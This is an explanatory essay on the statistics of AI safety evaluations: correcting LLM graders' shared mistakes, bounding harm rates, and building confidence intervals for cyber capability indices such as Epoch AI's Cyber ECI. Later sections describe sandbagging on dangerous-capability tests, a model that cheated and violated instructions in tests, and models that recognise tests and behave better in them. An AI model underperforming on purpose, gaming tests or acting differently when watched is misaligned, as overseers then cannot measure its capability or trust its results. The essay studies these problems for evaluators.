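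Dell and Rambachan prove that, when the rate of harm differs between two sets of answers, the grader's error rates and the probability that an answer is harmful given the grader's verdict can't both stay the same unless the verdict perfectly reveals which answers are harmful. The evaluator therefore has to choose which to treat as stable. They suggest starting with stable error rates when the thing being measured produces the signal, as a burned field changes a satellite image. Harmful text fits that description because the grader reads the text itself. But the kind of harm may change along with its frequency, and then sensitivity will change too.

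### Three graders and no human labels

Without human labels, flags alone give no information about the rate of harm. Chen and colleagues show that any rate from 0% to 100% fits the data equally well, because the flags could be unrelated to harm. Unless something rules that out, a valid 95% interval must be the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

With three graders, we can estimate the rate of harm and each grader's sensitivity and specificity if the graders' mistakes are independent, meaning that their verdicts are unrelated once we know whether an answer is harmful. Three yes-or-no verdicts have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies sum to one, so the data supply seven numbers for estimating these seven unknowns.

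The solution resembles the method for three tests of a child's skill, with each grader's J as its loading. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the shares that the graders flag, then

Cov(F₁, F₂) = π(1 − π) J₁J₂

and likewise for the other two pairs. The covariances alone can't separate π from the Js, so the analyst also uses a three-way product:

T = E[(F₁ − f₁)(F₂ − f₂)(F₃ − f₃)] = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) J₁J₂J₃

Dividing T by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels the Js:

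T / √(Cov₁₂ Cov₁₃ Cov₂₃) = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π))

Suppose each grader flags 18% of the answers, each covariance is 0.0576 and T is 0.0369. The ratio is 2.67, so π is 10%. Each J is then √(0.0576/0.09) = 0.8, and the flagged share of 18% implies that every grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. This calculation uses no human labels and assumes only that the graders do better than chance and make independent mistakes.

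Egami and Shin weaken the independence assumption. Their graders' mistakes need to be independent only among answers with the same observed features, such as length, language or difficulty. If all the graders struggle with long answers, for example, the analyst can estimate separate error rates for long and short ones. The method then applies a Rogan–Gladen correction to each verdict:

M = (F − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

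M averages 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones. With three graders, the method combines the corrected verdicts as

M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

This also averages 1 or 0 and is less sensitive to errors in the estimated error rates. If M₁ averages 1 + e for harmful answers instead of 1, the first two terms rise by e each and the last falls by 2e, so the error cancels.

Egami and Shin tested the method on regression coefficients, of which a rate is the simplest case. In simulations based on 12,973 political advertisements, with three graders whose mistakes were independent by construction, their 95% intervals had 94.8% coverage. Treating the graders' majority vote as the truth reduced coverage to 1.8% with three graders, and coverage was still only 53.8% with 15.

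Another test used real data, where nobody knows whether the assumption holds. Experts had coded 1,412 online complaints in China for accusations of wrongdoing by officials, and three AI models labelled the same complaints. Over 500 resamples of the complaints, the method's intervals contained the estimate based on the experts' labels 86.2% of the time. The figure was between 15.4% and 57.2% when one AI model's labels were treated as correct, and 98.1% when 500 expert labels were added to the AI labels. The new method did much better than no correction, but 86.2% is well short of 95%. Mistakes shared by the models may be part of the reason, since two of the three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.

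### Shared mistakes

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and another 10% are harmless but look dangerous, such as a textbook explanation of how a poison works. Three graders each flag both kinds with probability 0.9 and all other answers with probability 0.1. The flags have the same pattern as if 20% of the answers were harmful and the graders made independent mistakes. The three-grader method therefore gives an estimate of 20%, twice the true rate, and fits the data perfectly.

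With four or more graders, there are more pattern frequencies than unknowns, so the analyst can test whether independent mistakes fit the data. Four graders give six spare equations. But in this example the independence assumption would pass the test with any number of graders, because the graders all confuse the same two kinds of answer. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for a safety claim, because the method counts a kind of harm as harmless if none of the graders recognises it.

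AI models share mistakes. Dell and Rambachan cite research by Kim and colleagues, who looked at cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. On another, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes, so replacing weak graders with strong ones may not make their errors independent.

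In the toxicity data, the three graders (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2) made the same mistakes much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, compared with about 4.5% under independence. They also all flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, compared with about 0.3% under independence.

Chen and colleagues also published how often each pattern of flags occurred, so we can apply the three-grader formulas above. The formulas give a toxicity rate of 51%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 57%, but the experts classified 65% of the responses as toxic. The formulas also imply that GPT-4 caught 97% of the toxic responses, but it caught 80%. As with the two reading-heavy tests of children's skills, the method counted shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Adjusting for features of the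 text, as Egami and Shin do, might have removed some of this error.

They recommend choosing graders from different model families and varying the prompts. An analyst can also group related models and assume independence only between groups, as in Hu's method with three groups of tests. These steps make independence more plausible, but they wouldn't help with a textbook explanation that graders from every family misclassify.

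### Bounds instead of independence

An analyst who doubts the independence assumption can report a range. In the textbook example, if the analyst can defend the claim that at most 5% of answers look dangerous but are harmless, the estimate of 20% becomes a range from 15% to 20%. Allowing more dependence widens the range. With a limit of 10%, it runs from 10% to 20%, which includes the true rate.

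Chen and colleagues allow the graders' mistakes to depend on each other in any way. They require only a minimum sensitivity, a, and a minimum specificity, b, for each grader, usually from human labels. Harmful answers must produce flags on at least a share aπ of all answers, so π can't exceed f/a. The flagged share also can't exceed π + (1 − π)(1 − b), which would require the grader to catch all the harm and have the most false positives allowed. Together these give

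(f + b − 1)/b ≤ π ≤ f/a

For the running example, with f = 5%, a = 0.80 and b = 0.97, the range is 2.1% to 6.3%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of 2.6% is within this range, but it requires the exact error rates, not just minimums.

For the toxicity data, the three graders' ranges overlap from 49.7% to 70.7%. Replacing the estimated error rates with lower confidence limits widens the overlap to 46.8% to 74.4%. Both ranges contain the experts' figure of 65%, which the three-grader interval missed. GPT-4 alone determines both ends, so the two weaker graders do not tighten the bounds.

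A range this wide can still answer a practical question. If a developer promises a rate below 10% and the grader flags 5%, the promise could be false only if the grader misses at least half of the harmful answers. Dell and Rambachan recommend reporting such thresholds because readers can compare them with the grader's record on other tasks.

### From test prompts to real use

Even a perfect grader measures harm only on the prompts in the test. If w_k is the share of real use made up of prompts of type k, and π_k is the rate of harmful answers to that type, the rate in use is

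w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + …

Suppose half of a test's prompts are attempts to provoke harmful answers, which succeed 5% of the time, and the other half are ordinary questions, which lead to harmful answers 0.02% of the time. The average rate of harmful answers on the test is about 2.5%. If only one real prompt in 1,000 is such an attempt, the rate in use is about 0.025%, a hundred times lower. A confidence interval around 2.5% does not account for that difference, even if the evaluator corrects for the grader's mistakes.

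Reweighting the test in this way requires enough prompts of every type. If only 30 of 3,000 prompts are of the most dangerous type and none leads to harm, the 95% upper limit for that type is about 9.5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 such prompts. The test gives no upper limit for a type it leaves out. The weights can also change, since people who find a prompt that works will reuse and share it. Reweighting also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true.

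Where privacy rules allow it, a developer can draw a random sample of real conversations and have people label some of them. This deals with both the grader's errors and the choice of prompts, because the sample comes from the population of interest. The resulting interval covers the rate for the users and period sampled. Developers can't use this method for a model they haven't released yet, so test prompts are the only evidence in that case.

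## Ruling out a dangerous level of cyber capability

Before release, a developer has no real conversations to sample, but it can still assess what the model can do. If the model can't break into well-defended computer systems, it can't do so for a criminal, however the request is worded. To use this argument, the developer has to show that the model's capability is below some dangerous level.

### Epoch AI's Cyber ECI

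The Cyber ECI, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, is a version of the general Epoch Capabilities Index for skill in computer security, mostly at attacking systems. The indices for mathematics and software engineering keep the general index's benchmark difficulties and slopes and re-estimate each model's capability from its scores in that subject. The general index has too few cyber benchmarks for this, so Epoch AI adds 34 and refits all the benchmarks together by least squares, the general index's older method. Models with scores on both the new and old benchmarks link the two sets. Epoch AI then holds the refitted difficulties and slopes fixed and finds the capability that best fits each model's cyber scores alone. The scale again puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

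The joint refit produces 200 bootstrap versions of the difficulties and slopes. For each version, Epoch AI resamples every model's cyber scores 10 times and re-estimates the model's capability each time, giving 2,000 estimates per model. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these estimates.

Even with two thousand samples, coverage depends on how many benchmarks the model was tested on. Epoch AI requires at least two for a domain-specific score. With two scores, a quarter of the resamples contain only the first benchmark and a quarter only the second. If the difficulties and slopes were known exactly, the interval would run from one benchmark's estimate to the other's. Two independent estimates, each as likely to be too high as too low, fall on opposite sides of the truth half the time, so this "90%" interval would have 50% coverage. With four equally noisy benchmarks,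 coverage would be roughly 75%. Uncertainty about the difficulties and slopes widens the real intervals, which raises coverage somewhat.

The joint refit can also hide cyber capability that exceeds a model's general capability, which the index is meant to detect. OpenAI publishes results on its internal cyber tests for its own models. Suppose those models are all 5 points better at hacking than at everything else. The joint refit gives each model a single capability estimate, which depends mostly on its general scores if it has more of those. In that case, the refit would estimate the internal tests to be about 5 points easier than they are, and the second step, which estimates capability from those tests, would miss the 5-point advantage. This problem is much smaller for benchmarks that have been run on many developers' models.

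Epoch AI has mostly reported the results as leads and lags in time. In June, its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an early version with about fifteen benchmarks. It put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the top open-weight model, level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier.

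The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a similar comparison with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent because the June version of the Cyber ECI included several of AISI's tests.

All these results compare models with each other. They also mostly concern exploit development, turning a known weakness into a working attack. Finding the weakness is a separate skill, and as of June the best models had saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding weaknesses in source code.

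### Putting the danger line on the scale

Developers describe dangerous levels of capability in words. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rated a model "High" for cybersecurity if the model removed bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do that by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Someone has to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened". An index built mostly on known weaknesses also covers only part of this definition.

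The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, calls it "inherently difficult" to set clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk. Defenders patch old weaknesses while new ones appear, and the skills that help an attacker also help a defender. The level of capability that counts as dangerous can therefore change even when the model's own capability does not.

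An evaluator could estimate what score the line corresponds to by finding models that have done what its wording describes and looking up their scores. The line is then an estimate too. Suppose it is at 165 with a standard error of 2, and the new model's score has an independent standard error of 1.5. The difference has a standard error of 2.5, so the model must score below 160.9 for the evaluator to be 95% confident that it is under the line. If the line were known exactly, a score of 162.5 would be low enough.

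A successful attack shows that a model is capable of it, but a failure may come from the model or from the way people tested it. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI couldn't replicate the result with Chrome, but adds that "better prompting or a stronger model could change that".

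A score of zero may not rule out a dangerous success rate, even on a good test. On CyScenarioBench, which requires carrying out attacks from start to finish, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%. If a zero came from 20 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 14%. An attacker with a 14% chance per attempt who also tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

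### Errors that push in one direction

For a safety claim, θ should be the available capability, meaning the most that a competent attacker could get out of the model. Tests measure shown capability, which is what the model did with the tools, budget and prompts that the evaluator happened to use. A model's estimated score can then be written as

X = θ − s + c + ε

Here ε is chance error, which averages to zero. The shortfall s is the gap between available and shown capability, and c is the boost from contamination or cheating. Neither s nor c can be negative, so adding more questions doesn't average them out.

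Token limits are one reason a model may score below its capability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens. For AISI's simulated networks, Epoch AI uses runs with 100 million tokens, forty times as many. The exception is GPT-4o, an older model whose performance had levelled off far below its limit of 10 million. A fixed limit may therefore lower a strong model's score a lot without affecting a weak model's, so the shortfall probably grows with capability.

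More computation at test time can measurably raise a model's score. Extended reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the general index by 4.4 points. The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI counts one of its internal cyber tests as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10% chance per attempt would pass 81% of the time.

Testing a model without tools can also make its score too low. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers combine them with other software. The direction of this error is hard to dispute, though Booz Allen is a defense contractor and may have commercial reasons to stress the threat. Missing results can lower a score too. Mythos Preview completely took over one of AISI's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model did so. Epoch AI had to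 leave this result out of the index because AISI hadn't published the model's average progress on that network.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this if it detected a test of dangerous capabilities and predicted that a high score would lead to restrictions. Sandbagging could affect every test at once, and unlike the shortfall from a small budget, it wouldn't necessarily shrink with a larger one.

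Contamination and cheating raise the score. *FrontierCyber*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, notes that models are saturating many established benchmarks and that the rest often rely on documented vulnerabilities or public write-ups. A model may have read the solution during training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 violated instructions in Irregular's tests and carried out successful multistage attacks in separate tests.

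Rearranging the equation shows which of these errors matters for safety:

θ = X + s − c − ε

An upper limit on θ needs a maximum for s but not for c, because contamination can only make the limit higher than necessary. Someone who wants to show that a model *is* dangerous needs a maximum for c instead.

Contamination of other models is an exception. If the older models had memorised a benchmark's answers, the joint refit would underestimate the benchmark's difficulty, and so would also underestimate the capability of a new model that hadn't seen the answers.

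### An interval for a capability that is only partly identified

Suppose a cyber benchmark has 100 tasks and the testing software breaks on 10 of them. The model solves 45 of the 90 that ran. Its success rate on all 100 could be from 45%, if it would have failed all 10, to 55%, if it would have solved them all. No number of reruns of the 90 working tasks would narrow this range, so it is an identified set. With a slope of 0.21, as in the earlier single-benchmark example, the set is 1.9 points wide on the capability scale.

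*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) uses missing data like these as its main example. It points out that an analyst must choose between an interval that contains the whole identified set with 95% probability and one that can be narrower because it only has to contain the true value with 95% probability. A developer who wants to know one model's capability needs the second kind.

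If a model has an estimated Cyber ECI of 158 with a standard error of 1.5, its naive 95% interval is 158 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or 155.1 to 160.9. This seems to place the model below a threshold of 165. But suppose the evaluator can defend the assumptions that the shortfall is between 0 and 6 points and that contamination hasn't inflated the score. The naive interval would contain θ about 2% of the time if the true shortfall were 6, and 48% of the time if it were 3.

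The estimated identified set runs from 158 to 164. Adding 1.96 standard errors at each end would cover the whole set, but Imbens and Manski noticed that this is more than the true value needs. If the shortfall is really zero, θ is at the bottom of the set. The interval then misses θ when the estimate is too high by more than the lower margin, but it could miss on the other side only if the estimate were more than 6 points too low. That is four standard errors, so it practically never happens. The whole 5% error rate can go on one side, and 1.645 standard errors is enough. Since the analyst doesn't know which end θ is near, the same margin applies at both:

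158 − 1.645 × 1.5 = 155.5

164 + 1.645 × 1.5 = 166.5

The valid interval is therefore 155.5 to 166.5, and it doesn't exclude a line at 165.

The shortcut fails when the identified set is narrow, because θ is then close to both ends and the estimate can miss in either direction. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the multiplier C to solve

Φ(C + W/σ) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where W is the width of the set, σ is the standard error and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. When W is zero, C is the usual 1.96. When W is 6 and σ is 1.5, C is 1.645.

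| Largest shortfall allowed | C | 95% interval | Excludes 165? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.96 | 155.1 to 160.9 | Yes |
| 1 point | 1.73 | 155.4 to 161.6 | Yes |
| 3 points | 1.65 | 155.5 to 163.5 | Yes |
| 6 points | 1.645 | 155.5 to 166.5 | No |
| 10 points | 1.645 | 155.5 to 170.5 | No |

More data of the same quality would shrink the margins but not the 6 points between the ends. With nine times as much data and the same estimate, the standard error falls to 0.5 and the interval becomes 157.2 to 164.8, which just excludes 165. A line at 163 would stay inside the interval however many questions the model answered. Only a smaller shortfall or a lower score could exclude it.

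In this example the width is an assumption, so it has no sampling error. If the analyst estimates it from data, the formula needs more care. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) showed that the general version of Imbens and Manski's result implicitly requires "superefficient" estimation, which in effect means that the error in the estimated width must vanish as the true width approaches zero. The paper also offers alternatives that don't depend on this.

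With a set as wide as the one in the example, the main effect of having to estimate the maximum shortfall is to increase the standard error of the upper end, which raises the limit. If the estimate is 6 with an independent standard error of 1, the upper end has a standard error of 1.8, and the limit rises from 166.5 to 167.0.

### Where a bound on the shortfall could come from

An evaluator can read the failed attempts and count those that failed because of the software, the time limit or an ambiguous instruction. Treating them all as possible successes gives an upper limit on the part of the shortfall caused by these problems. The limit doesn't cover tasks that the model would have solved with better tools.

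To account for an attacker's larger budget, the evaluator can run the model at several levels of spending and extend the trend. Suppose the tests spend $10 per task and each tenfold increase adds 2 points. An attacker who spends $1,000, about what each Firefox attack cost, would gain 4 points. The trend may not continue that far, but the evaluator can partly check it by running a few tasks at the higher budget.

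Old models offer a broader check, because people keep finding better ways to use them after release. Suppose an evaluator retests 39 older models with the best current tools, and none gains more than 6 points over its score at release. If the new model is like a random draw from the same group, the chance that it will gain more than all 39 did is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Spending the other 2.5% on sampling error gives an upper limit of

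158 + 6 + 1.96 × 1.5 = 166.9

with at least 95% coverage. The weak point is the comparison with a random draw. If stronger models gain more from tools and budgets, as seems likely, the newest model is the one most likely to break the record. The retests also can't reveal a shortfall that nobody has yet found a way to remove.

Sometimes a weaker claim is enough. If anyone can already download a model that scores 165, the developer of a new model may only want to show that it is less capable than that one. When both models took the same tests with the same tools and budget, subtracting one score from the other cancels any shortfall they share, so the evaluator only needs to bound how much their shortfalls differ.

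Every one of these bounds involves judgment. One evaluator will defend 3 points and another 10, and the answer to the safety question changes between them. The naive interval also involves a judgment, though an unstated one. It sets the maximum shortfall at zero, which is probably the least believable choice available.

People can also test a stated bound. If an outside team raises the model's score by 8 points with better tools, a bound of 6 was wrong, unless noise in the two scores explains the excess. A developer's assurance that it tried hard to get the best out of the model is much harder to refute. Readers can also vary the bound. In the example, the conclusion "below 165" holds for any maximum shortfall up to about 4.5 points. Extended reasoning added 4.4 points to one model, so a reader would probably conclude that the margin is too thin.

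### When the capability argument runs out

Limits on capability matter a great deal in real safety assessments. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, with separate claims about what the models can do and how they are disposed to behave. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training.

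They were much less satisfied with the evidence about disposition. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

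An assessment's sensitivity, meaning its chance of detecting a problem that exists, matters more than how many tests the model passes. Suppose a model has a 10% prior chance of being seriously misaligned and the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 1.1% if the assessment would catch 90% of misaligned models, but only to 8.2% if it would catch 20%. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March and disagreed with Anthropic mainly about this sensitivity, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations.

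Capability is easier to bound than disposition because a harmful act requires skill, and skill shows up as success on tasks. An outside team can look for a better way to use the model and report how much its score rose. There is no equivalent check for a good disposition, since an untrustworthy model that recognises tests can give exactly the same answers as a trustworthy one.

The two questions partly overlap, however, because the shortfall s includes deliberate underperformance. A small bound on s therefore assumes that the model isn't holding back, which is a claim about its disposition. This assumption is fairly safe for a weak model, because holding back consistently across dozens of tests takes considerable skill, but it becomes less safe as models improve.

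The margin may already be thin in another area, the automation of AI research, for which Anthropic's framework sets an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment for which METR had extensive non-public data, accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.
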